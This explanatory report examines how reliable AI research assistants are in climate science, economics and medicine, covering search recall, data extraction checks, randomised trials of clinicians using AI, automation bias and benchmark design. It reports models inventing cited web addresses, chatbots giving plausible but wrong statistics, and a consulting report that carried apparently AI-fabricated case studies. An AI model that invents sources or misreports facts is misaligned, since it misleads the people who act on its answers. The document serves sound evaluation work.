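By the usual Elo formula, GPT-5 would beat the hybrid answer about 76% of the time if the automated judge decided, but only 35% of the time if the experts did. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the experts had grown used to Gemini's style while editing its drafts. The senior scientists sided with the judge, and by their ratings GPT-5 would win 68% of the time. However, they were co-authors of the paper, they reviewed just 72 comparisons, chosen from those on which the judge and the experts had disagreed, and their ratings have margins of error of more than 100 Elo points.

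Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed people with PhD-level training in knowledge and presentation. The models' references were much weaker. The prompt required a web address for every piece of evidence, and the models invented 10–25% of these addresses, with o3 near the top of that range. Following the criteria for each question, the judge often gave high marks to correct information that had no source.

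The models had no access to search, so those rates don't apply to research assistants. All the models also now have successors. The researchers list testing systems with search as a next step. None of these climate tests measures how often an assistant that searches and cites states the scenario, region and period when it reports a projection.

### What an economic answer has to contain

An answer to an economic question has to separate correlation from cause. Suppose a survey finds that girls in households that receive cash transfers attend school less than other girls. Governments give transfers to poor families, whose daughters would have missed more school anyway, so the transfers may well have raised attendance. An assistant that cites the survey as evidence that transfers fail has reported the correlation accurately but may have the direction of the effect wrong.

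A report also has to name the data release it uses. Statistics offices publish early estimates of national output and revise them as more complete records arrive. In a fictional country, the first release puts output at 500 billion in 2024 and 510 billion in 2025, which is growth of 2.0%. A later release revises these figures to 510 and 522 billion, or growth of 2.4%. A report that gives 2.0% and links to the first release cites its source correctly, but the number is out of date. An assistant could make a larger error by taking 2024 from the old release and 2025 from the new one, which gives 4.4%, even though both inputs would pass a citation check.

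Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) warn in *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, that chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures" when people ask for official statistics. An economics blog post, *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), describes one of their experiments. The researchers asked a chatbot for a table of growth rates in seven large economies from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, and repeated the request ten times in one conversation. Each table should have held the same 56 numbers. This is a lenient test of consistency because the model can draw on its earlier answers.

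The proposed remedy is to have the language model write a query and take the number from the official database. This prevents invented figures and makes it easy to identify which data release a number came from. The model can still query the wrong series, such as growth that hasn't been adjusted for inflation.

A good answer also includes disagreements between studies and possible explanations for them. For example, studies may find different effects of attendance conditions because some countries enforce them and others don't.

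### When a finding doesn't travel

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested in *EconCausal* whether models can predict how an effect changes with its setting. They used language models to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers later published in leading economics and finance journals. In the first task, a model reads a description of the setting, a cause and an outcome, then predicts whether the study found a positive effect, a negative effect, no statistically significant effect or a mixed result.

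The best of the 19 models got about 84% right. But averaged across models and tasks, accuracy was 78% for positive effects, 64% for negative effects, 35% for mixed results and 19% for studies that found no significant effect. If the minister used a model with this bias, it would tend to predict that cash transfers improve test scores, when their effect on learning is small at best.

The second task adds a finding from another study. For example, a model might be told that larger subsidies raised insurance take-up in a field experiment in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, then be asked to predict their effect on an American insurance exchange. Models averaged 75% on 415 such pairs, only slightly better than the 70% they would have scored by repeating the first study's result every time.

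The informative cases are the 124 pairs in which the two studies disagree, where the average fell to 44%, with a range from 14% for the small Qwen3 8B to 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did 11.5 points better on these cases when they didn't see the first study. That should worry anyone building a research assistant, which works by giving its model findings from other places. Assistants should not necessarily ignore related studies, though, because the extra finding probably helps when the studies agree.

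The low scores also reflect how hard the results are to predict. Three economists answered ten questions per task. On the pairs that disagreed, the economists got 47% right, while the commercial models got 36% right on the same questions. In other tasks the economists did worse than the models. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experts can't reliably predict these findings either.

*EconCausal* tests prediction from memory. An assistant with search could open the second study and read the result, and a model may already have seen some of these well-known papers in training, so the scores don't estimate how often a cited economic answer is wrong. They do show which answer a model is likely to favor when a search returns a trial from the wrong country.

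### How many trials does ImpactAI find?

The clearest measurement of a working research assistant in economics concerns search. In the World Bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind*, published on 18 November 2026, the ImpactAI team took 29 systematic reviews and listed the included trials that were also in ImpactAI's database, which then held 7,354 trials. The team counted how many of the listed trials each search method found.

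The first method searches by catalogue label. A model translates the question into the labels the database uses for each trial, such as the programme, the outcome and the country. This found 45% of the known trials on average and took a median of six seconds. It handles synonyms well, because "cash transfer" and "unconditional grant" can share a label, but it fails when the catalogue has no label for the topic. One user asked what helps households recover from natural disasters. The catalogue had a label for drought but none for natural disasters in general, so a label search would have missed floods and earthquakes.

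The second method searches by meaning. It converts the question and each trial result into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. This search also returns trials that only sound relevant, such as a study of classroom tablets for a question about AI tutors, so a language model reads the closest candidates and rejects those that don't fit. Each candidate pairs a programme with an outcome, so one trial can supply many candidates.

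By screening the 2,500 closest pairs, this method found 85% of the known trials in a median of 77 seconds. Combining it with the label search raised the share to 88%. The closest 1,000 pairs yielded about 83%, and screening another 1,500 added only two points, so a deeper search would probably recover few of the missing trials. Some of those trials may have been among the candidates that the language model rejected.

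These percentages exclude trials missing from ImpactAI's database. If the database held 60% of the trials in a review and the combined search found 88% of those, the user would see 53% of the review's trials. The figures are not comparable with Elicit's search recall, which counts studies missing from its database as failures. ImpactAI's database has also grown to more than 15,000 trials since the test, so on a broad question the closest 2,500 pairs may now include a smaller share of the relevant ones. The developers ran the test on one collection and warn against assuming that the lessons apply elsewhere.

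ImpactAI averages the effects it retrieves, so a missing trial can change the average a ministry sees. In this fictional example, 20 trials tested payments to keep girls in school. Eight tested large monthly transfers, and each raised attendance by eight percentage points. Twelve tested small bursaries, and each raised attendance by two points. The catalogue has an entry for cash transfers but none for bursaries, and every trial has the same weight.

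| Search | Transfer trials found | Bursary trials found | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 8 | 12 | 4.4 points |
| By label (45%) | 8 | 1 | 7.3 points |
| By meaning (85%) | 8 | 9 | 4.8 points |

A ministry that funds any programme with an estimated effect of at least five points would approve this one after a search by label and reject it after either of the other two searches. If each search had missed trials at random, the average would have been less precise but not systematically too high. Missing trials bias the average when they differ from the rest, and the trials a catalogue misses tend to be similar to one another.

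In an older FAQ, written when the team expected to launch ImpactAI in spring 2025, the World Bank says the tool "guarantees accuracy" because it draws on validated studies. Using validated studies makes invented evidence less likely, but it can't guarantee an accurate average when the search misses some of them.

### Checking the effects that AI extracts

Each effect in the average also has to be accurate. The World Bank's *Extracting experimental data from studies* explains how ImpactAI builds its database. Language models pick out the tables with a trial's main results, match each effect to the right programme and comparison group, and record how precise it is. A separate language model then scores every entry against the paper, and people review those with low scores.

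Seven annotators with master's degrees in economics prepared a gold standard. The World Bank reports that the system's precision is close to that of experts but does not give a percentage. The system has more trouble with trials that combine many treatments, papers that report too few descriptive statistics, and tables that run over many pages.

The World Bank also notes that the average effect in its database, 0.07 standard deviations, matches the average in other large collections. This is weak evidence of accuracy because errors can cancel out. If the system swapped the effects of two programmes, the average would stay the same, but the better programme would look worse.

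DEVIDENCE, short for "development evidence", is a similar project with more human checking. The Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS) is building it with Northwestern University's Global Poverty Research Lab and the non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action. In BITSS's *DEVIDENCE* (2026), the team estimates that people would need ten hours per paper to record every effect by hand, or $5 million for about 20,000 evaluations at $25 an hour. (Another of its pages gives five to six hours per study, which would roughly halve the cost.)

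According to BITSS's *Evidence Aggregation*, nobody accepts an extracted value on the first pass:

1. A language model and ordinary code extract the effects and other details from the full text.
2. A script rereads each figure at its source, and a second model checks every field against the paper.
3. An AI agent approves each stage before the next begins.
4. Scholars from low- and middle-income countries review the results.
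5. People inspect a log of the models' decisions, with the supporting evidence, before anything enters the database.

The team also wants the system to extract the same effect even if someone runs it hundreds of times or replaces the model. Papers measure similar outcomes in different units, so the team first worked with other institutions on a shared set of fields and definitions to establish what counts as the same effect.

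Checking a number against its source will catch a 0.09 that was copied as 0.9. It is less likely to reveal an effect that the first model never extracted, and some development papers report hundreds of effects. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may also defer to it. Having someone who hasn't seen the AI's output count the effects in each paper would test for both problems.

The DEVIDENCE team plans to go further than most checks by linking published results to the original survey data, where researchers have shared it, and using that data to verify the results. Recalculating an effect can expose an error in the paper itself. Cash transfers are among the first five subjects the project will cover. In late 2026 its website still listed the data as "coming soon", and the project had published no accuracy results.

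### Tests of financial research agents

The closest thing to a test of deep research agents in economics is a finance test, *FinDeepResearch* (2025), in which agents write full reports on listed companies. According to *FinNextAssist* (2026), it covers 64 companies in eight markets and four languages and has 15,808 marking items, about 247 per company. The items range from recognising a figure to calculating with it and interpreting it. *FinNextAssist* also uses the Finance Agent Benchmark, which has 50 public questions about companies' filings with the US regulator.

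These tests are more relevant to a stock analyst's work than to a ministry's. Questions about a company's accounts usually have a definite answer, while estimates of a minimum wage's effect depend on which studies one trusts. *ICBCBench* (2026) is closer to a ministry's work because its topics include macroeconomic strategy and policy research as well as banking and trading.

*FinanceHarness* (2026) points out that most tests of research agents use the live web, or one snapshot of it, without a cut-off date for each question. An agent that has to forecast a company's results may then find an article that reports them. In economics, a live search could also return a revised growth rate that a tester marks wrong because the answer key has the first release. Freezing the sources at a set date for each question would solve both problems.

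### Why medical results can't fill the gap

An assistant that scores well in medicine may not do as well in economics or climate science, because the kinds of evidence differ so much. Much medical research consists of controlled trials, published in papers that follow reporting guidelines and have identifiers from one large database. Economists often have to infer causes from events that nobody randomised, and their work may circulate for years as working papers whose estimates change between versions. Climate projections for 2090 come from models and depend on emissions that haven't happened yet.

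A medical test therefore can't reveal some of the most important errors an assistant could make in climate science and economics. If no question involves national accounts or emissions scenarios, the test can't show whether the assistant would mix two releases of the accounts or drop a scenario. An assistant could also extract every drug dose correctly and still treat a correlation between transfers and attendance as causal.

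Scores can differ between fields even when the task is nearly the same. Lacombe and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash restore the ratings that the World Health Organization's cancer agency gives to possible causes of cancer. It scored 60–66% (apparently accuracy), compared with at most 45% on the IPCC's labels. The cancer test had five possible ratings and the climate test four, so guessing would have scored lower on the cancer test. Someone who had seen only the cancer result would have expected too much of the model on climate.

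## Do people who use the tool reach better conclusions?

Tests of an AI assistant score what the tool writes, but a ministry acts on what its adviser concludes from it. An adviser interested in schooling might ask "Do cash transfers work?" and get an accurate report that is mostly about household spending. The adviser might dismiss a correct finding, such as that test scores hardly changed, because it contradicts a lecture from years ago. Or the adviser might copy a wrong number into a memo without opening the source. Psychologists call this overreliance on a machine's output automation bias.

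People can catch a tool's mistakes, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how good their conclusions will be when they use it. Measuring that requires comparing people who use the tool with people who don't, preferably in a randomised trial.

### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of this kind, now dated because it used GPT-4 in late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

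GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, but that figure comes from only three runs on the six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions or rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

An Oxford-led study published in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, shows more of what goes wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

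The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which mostly used web searches or their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action, with 43% right overall.

Some of the loss came from people leaving out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models ended up mentioning a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations. More was lost when participants made their final lists. In at least 31 of every 100 conversations, a relevant condition came up but the participant left it off the list. Choosing well was hard because only about a third of the conditions the models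 suggested were right.

The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are outdated, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues also tried two ways to predict the results without human participants. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. Language models playing patients did better than the participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

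Later trials with doctors are more encouraging. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave complex kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 37.2% of cases without AI and in 57.5% with prepared suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

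Participants did worse than GPT-5 mainly because they often did not adopt its correct suggestions. In 178 cases the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but participants corrected only 85 of those answers. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so the risk of being misled by a bad suggestion is probably greater than one in 69.

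The trial also shows why a control group matters. Before seeing any suggestions, participants in the AI group got only 25.4% right, compared with 37.2% in the control group. Perhaps people try less hard when they know that help is coming. After seeing the suggestions, the AI group scored 32 percentage points higher than on their first answers, but only 20 points higher than the control group. Even the 20 points may overstate the benefit, because the control group had no other resources to consult, unlike the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial.

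Few trials follow what happens to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did, at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model built into the medical records. In the main analysis of 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had an estimated reduction of about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

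The clinicians with AI kept better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. This may not have changed outcomes much because most patients get better anyway. The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5%. In this setting, relying too little on the AI seems to have been a bigger problem than automation bias.

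People and AI together can also do better than either alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with just over a third for the people alone and about three-quarters for the best AI on each team. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses the people were offered, so most of the benefit came from choosing well between them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people reviewing legal cases with AI generally did better than people or AI alone, and caught most of the AI's mistakes.

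### Wrong answers that look well sourced

In most of these studies, people received advice without sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that works more like a research assistant. It searches guidelines, a textbook and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin conditions, saw the tool's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

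The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the question a second time.

The study's most useful result concerns the cases in which the doctor and the tool disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Doctor thought a citation supported the tool | Doctor thought none did |
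|---|---|---|
| Tool right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Tool wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When citations looked convincing, doctors made better decisions if the tool was right and much worse ones if it was wrong. They often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease and the right drug but didn't show that the answer was correct. This happened even though they had to judge every passage and the relevant sentences were highlighted.

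The second row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more inclined both to rate the passages favourably and to change their answers. An experiment that attached good and bad citations to the same wrong answers would separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the doctors' doubt.

Randomised evidence shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have been taught about AI's limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who got some wrong recommendations from AI with doctors whose AI advice was free of errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the others scored about 14 percentage points lower. Because both groups had AI advice, this difference measures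 the effect of the errors, although the newsletter attributes it to "AI exposure".

How a tool presents its help may affect how accurate people's conclusions are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain may be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its answer more often than not. The same pattern did not appear when people were given separate parts of the task without seeing the AI's answers.

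### Do readers open the sources?

In the experiment behind *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people reported more trust in a chatbot's answers when the answers had citations, even when the citations were random rather than relevant. Participants asked questions and got answers with no citations, one or five. The researchers also recorded who checked the citations, on the theory that checking is a sign of distrust. If that is right, the trust that citations create makes people less likely to check them.

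Usage logs give a rough idea of how often people question an answer in ordinary work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. This figure could understate how often they checked answers, because the logs don't show a scientist opening a paper in another window, or overstate it, because asking for a shorter paragraph counts as a revision.

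### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how organisations use AI agents. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 citations. *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*, published by eMarketer, quotes GPTZero's finding that five pointed accurately to real sources and 28 had paraphrased titles or fake components attached to a real source. The other 12 must have had different problems. Page (2026), in *KPMG's AI report becomes an accidental demo of AI hallucinations*, describes the faulty citations as ranging from mangled to partly fabricated or too vague to verify. Not all of the 40 faulty citations, then, were to sources that don't exist.

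The claims in the text were a more serious problem. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the report made false statements about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four disputed the claims, and the *Financial Times* verified the errors. KPMG then withdrew the report (Ha, 2026, *KPMG pulls report on AI usage due to apparent hallucinations*). GPTZero blames AI for the errors. The half-right references fit that explanation, but we can't tell from them which tool KPMG's staff used or who was meant to check its output.

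At five minutes per citation, someone could have opened all 45 in under four hours. They could have tested the case studies by emailing each of the four organisations. Instead, the report circulated for about eight months, long enough for other people and AI systems to repeat its claims.

A careful reader can catch some errors without opening a source. In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a report on loyalty schemes. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* explains that the report's summary put the whole market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30–50% of the points unused, while later pages put the unused points alone at over $200 billion.

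### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a claim pays when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an adviser wants to use an enrolment figure that has a 5% chance of being wrong. Opening the source would reveal 80% of such errors, and acting on a wrong figure would cost the ministry $2,000. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $80. If it takes ten minutes of the adviser's time at $60 an hour, it costs $10, so the adviser should check. If the figure is only background and a mistake would cost $100, the check is worth $4 and the adviser can skip it. If a mistake would cost $1 million, the check would be worth more than it costs even if only one claim in 50,000 were wrong.

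A check can also lead someone to reject a correct claim. If this happens with 2% of correct claims and costs $500 each time, it raises the average cost of a check by about $10, to about $20. The check is still worth more than it costs when 5% of claims are wrong, but not when 1% are wrong, because it is then worth only $16.

The chance of catching an error is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. In Chanda and colleagues' study, reading the source passage did not protect doctors who thought it supported the tool's wrong answer, and they usually gave up their own correct answer. A ministry could estimate how often it catches errors by planting a few known ones in draft reports and counting how many reach the final memo.

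The person who spends time checking is often not the one who bears the loss from an error. A consultant who skips the check may save four hours, while a client who acts on a false case study may lose much more. Under the formula, checking can therefore be worthwhile for everyone combined but not for the consultant, unless the damage to the firm's reputation is large enough.

A more accurate tool can also leave more errors in the finished work if its users check less. In this fictional example, users pick at random which claims to check, and checking a wrong claim always reveals the error.

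| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims per 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Share of claims that users check | 80% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 80 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 24 |

The newer tool makes 70% fewer errors than the older one, but its users miss 24 errors instead of 20 because they check fewer claims. If they had kept checking 80% of claims, they would have missed only six. Checking less saved them $6,000 (600 checks at $10 each), but the 18 extra missed errors cost $36,000 at $2,000 each, for a net loss of $30,000.

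Users can easily make this mistake because they see only the results of their own checks. Someone who checks 20 claims from the newer tool has a 54% chance of finding nothing wrong, compared with 12% for the older one. After a few sessions without finding an error, checking feels like a waste of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

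### Time saved, reported and measured

Time spent checking reduces what users gain from the tool. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a survey of more than 600 scientists. On average, they said AI saved them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses.

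These are the scientists' own estimates, and nobody timed the same work without AI. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. The report also draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, which show what people used it for but not how long the work would have taken without it.

Studies that timed people have found much smaller time savings. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 took about 82 seconds less per case, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more. Completion times did not differ in the kidney trial, and the median consultation in Kenya lasted 11 minutes with or without AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors deciding how to treat patients, those with GPT-4 took longer. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models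 for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that they took about 119 seconds longer per case and scored 6.5 percentage points higher.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because the doctors were working on single cases while the scientists were describing a whole week that might include coding and writing. AI could save hours on a first draft but no time on a diagnosis. The extra two minutes per case in the management trial may also have been worthwhile, since the doctors made better decisions. A ministry that wants to know whether an assistant saves its analysts time could randomly assign similar briefs to analysts with and without it, then time the work through to the final version, including checks and corrections.

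## How can a developer measure reliability domain by domain?

An education ministry choosing an assistant needs to know how well it answers questions about education, and an overall figure can't show that. A developer can measure this for education and other fields in eight steps:

1. State what the tool is for, who will use it and what they will do with its answers.
2. List the fields, and the types of task within each.
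3. Sample real questions from every field.
4. Add rare questions on which a mistake would be dangerous.
5. Define how severe each kind of error is before seeing any answers.
6. Score the answers without knowing which tool or version wrote them.
7. Report each field separately, with the number of answers and the uncertainty.
8. Test again after every change.

The intended use determines what to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a hiring tool. An employer who worries about missing strong candidates should look at recall, and one who wants to filter out weak candidates should look at precision. Likewise, an assistant that builds reading lists needs high recall, while one that supplies figures for a budget memo must extract them accurately.

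### Choosing the questions

Five fields and four types of task make 20 combinations, and checking 150 claims in each would take 1,250 hours at the DeepFact study's 25 minutes per claim. Few developers have time for that, but they can start with the combinations that people use for serious decisions and label the others untested.

The developer should draw a fixed number of questions from each combination instead of sampling all traffic at random. If 2% of questions concern climate, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten climate questions. The developer can still calculate an overall figure for any mix of domains by weighting each domain's results by its share of use.

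Logs leave out people who gave up on the tool or never tried it. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) started instead with interviews and a survey about what people would ask a deep research agent. Experts then drafted questions, asked two such agents what needed clarifying, and rewrote the questions in response. The 100 resulting tasks cover seven fields and took more than 1,500 hours of work. Clear questions make comparisons fairer, but real users often ask vague ones, so a developer should also test some questions in their original wording.

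Random sampling can also miss rare dangers. If one question in 500 involves a hazardous drug combination, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. Experts can write questions to cover these dangers, including some about retracted trials, revised economic data and topics that nobody has studied. Developers should report the results on these questions separately, because high scores on ordinary questions could otherwise hide the failures.

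### Scoring the answers

Each field needs its own examples of what makes an error severe. Tests of medical AI grade errors by the harm they could do to a patient. A developer might call an error in economics serious if it would reverse a spending decision, and an error in climate science serious if it would lead an engineer to choose the wrong drain.

To keep the scoring blind, the developer can remove logos and distinctive formatting and mix answers from the old and new versions in random order. If an automated judge does most of the scoring, people should check its scores separately in each field, because it may detect a wrong drug dose but miss a wrong growth rate. When Wang and colleagues asked automated judges for one overall rating, such as a score out of ten, the judges agreed with people less than 60% of the time. The judges often gave a vaguely favourable verdict without looking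 for specific errors, so the researchers switched to checklists, error counts and side-by-side comparisons.

The tester must also record which model answered. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when safety filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and at least one app noted the switch only in a separate log. The filters affect some fields much more than others. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports frequent refusals on tasks related to biology and cybersecurity. Counting answers from the substitute models as failures lowered the score on a legal research test from 55.3% to 54.3%, but lowered the score on another test, SRE Bench, from 22.9% to 10.7%.

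### DRACO, a test built from users' requests

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test that follows many of these steps. The test has 100 tasks in ten categories, all based on requests to Perplexity's deep research agent.

The team took a random sample of 1,000 difficult English requests from September and October 2025. It counted a request as difficult if the user had reacted badly to an answer, for example with a thumbs down. A language model removed personal details, then added context such as the user's likely profession. It also widened the scope, for instance from executive pay at one company to executive pay at three. The team filtered out vague, unbounded or easy requests, then chose 100 that matched the mix of fields on Perplexity.

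Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the marking criteria. One expert drafted a task's criteria with help from a language model, and a second reviewed them. If Perplexity's agent then scored above 90%, the task went back for revision, which happened with about 45% of tasks. The final version has about 39 criteria per task, roughly half of which check facts.

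Scores use the same weighting as ResearchRubrics but give no credit for partly met criteria. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. All these systems now have successors.

| Category | Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI o3 Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 86.0% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 66.7% |
| Academic | 80.2% | 82.8% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
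| Medicine | 73.6% | 80.5% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Finance | 56.3% | 71.0% | 49.4% | 42.1% |
| General knowledge | 70.8% | 66.3% | 59.6% | 51.5% |
| Shopping | 63.1% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 44.7% |
| Personal assistant | 68.5% | 63.8% | 61.9% | 49.4% |
| Technology | 66.6% | 63.1% | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| User experience design | 60.3% | 62.4% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Needle in a haystack | 68.4% | 58.1% | 62.8% | 54.5% |
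| Overall | 67.2% | 70.5% | 59.0% | 52.1% |

An overall score of 70.5% would mislead a lawyer and someone looking for an obscure fact in opposite directions. The categories also mix fields with types of task. "Needle in a haystack", for example, is a kind of search, which could be about law or medicine. Climate science and economics have no category of their own.

DRACO deducts points for some wrong statements, up to 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation, but the score can't fall below zero. If a medical report earns 160 of 200 possible points (80%) but loses 500 for recommending a lethal dose, its total is −340 and it scores 0%, the same as a blank page. DRACO also gives a pass rate, in which every criterion counts equally. A typical medical task has about 34 criteria, so the lethal dose would lower the pass rate by only about three percentage points. A hospital would also need to know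 how many reports contain a dangerous recommendation.

Zhong and colleagues report an overall score of 70.5 ± 0.3, but that margin covers only how much the score changed when the judge graded again, not how much it would change with different tasks. The published averages fit a split of 20 tasks in finance and only six each in law and medicine. With six medical tasks and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around an average of 80.5% would run from about 65% to 96%. In law, Perplexity's lead of 1.6 points over Claude Opus 4.6 with web search is far too small to show which is better.

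The choice of judge made a larger difference. Perplexity's score fell from 70.5% to 50.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and rose to 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept their order, but OpenAI's o3 agent led Claude Opus 4.5 by about five points with the Gemini judge and trailed it by nine with the Claude judge.

Nine of DRACO's ten researchers worked at Perplexity and the other at Harvard Business School, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*. Perplexity's agent came first in every category. In some ways the design put the agent at a disadvantage, because the tasks came from dissatisfied Perplexity users and the team revised those on which the agent did too well. But the context added to the tasks followed patterns associated with successful requests on Perplexity, and rival companies had no part in choosing the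 tasks. In Huang and colleagues' DRBench Pro, an outside test, OpenAI's o3 agent covered more of each topic than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. The two tests used different agent versions and measures, so this result doesn't refute DRACO's ranking, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the ranking holds elsewhere.

### How many answers are enough?

Elicit's 94% accuracy on 128 answers can illustrate how to calculate an uncertainty range. If *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of answers, the simplest 95% interval is

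*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives 90% to 98%, but the formula works poorly when *p* is close to 0% or 100%. A better one, called the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a tool gets 27 of 30 answers right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. Testing 30 questions per field can therefore identify a very unreliable tool, but it can't distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many answers.

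These intervals account for the chance involved in which questions the tester drew. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Users care about accuracy on the wider population, and two tools can differ clearly on the fixed set without good evidence that they differ on the wider population.

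When a sample of *n* independent answers contains no serious errors, 3/*n* is a quick approximation to the 95% upper limit on their rate. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports the claim that the rate is below about 1%. Each field needs its own clean sample of 300, so a developer who wants to make this claim for six fields needs 1,800 answers.

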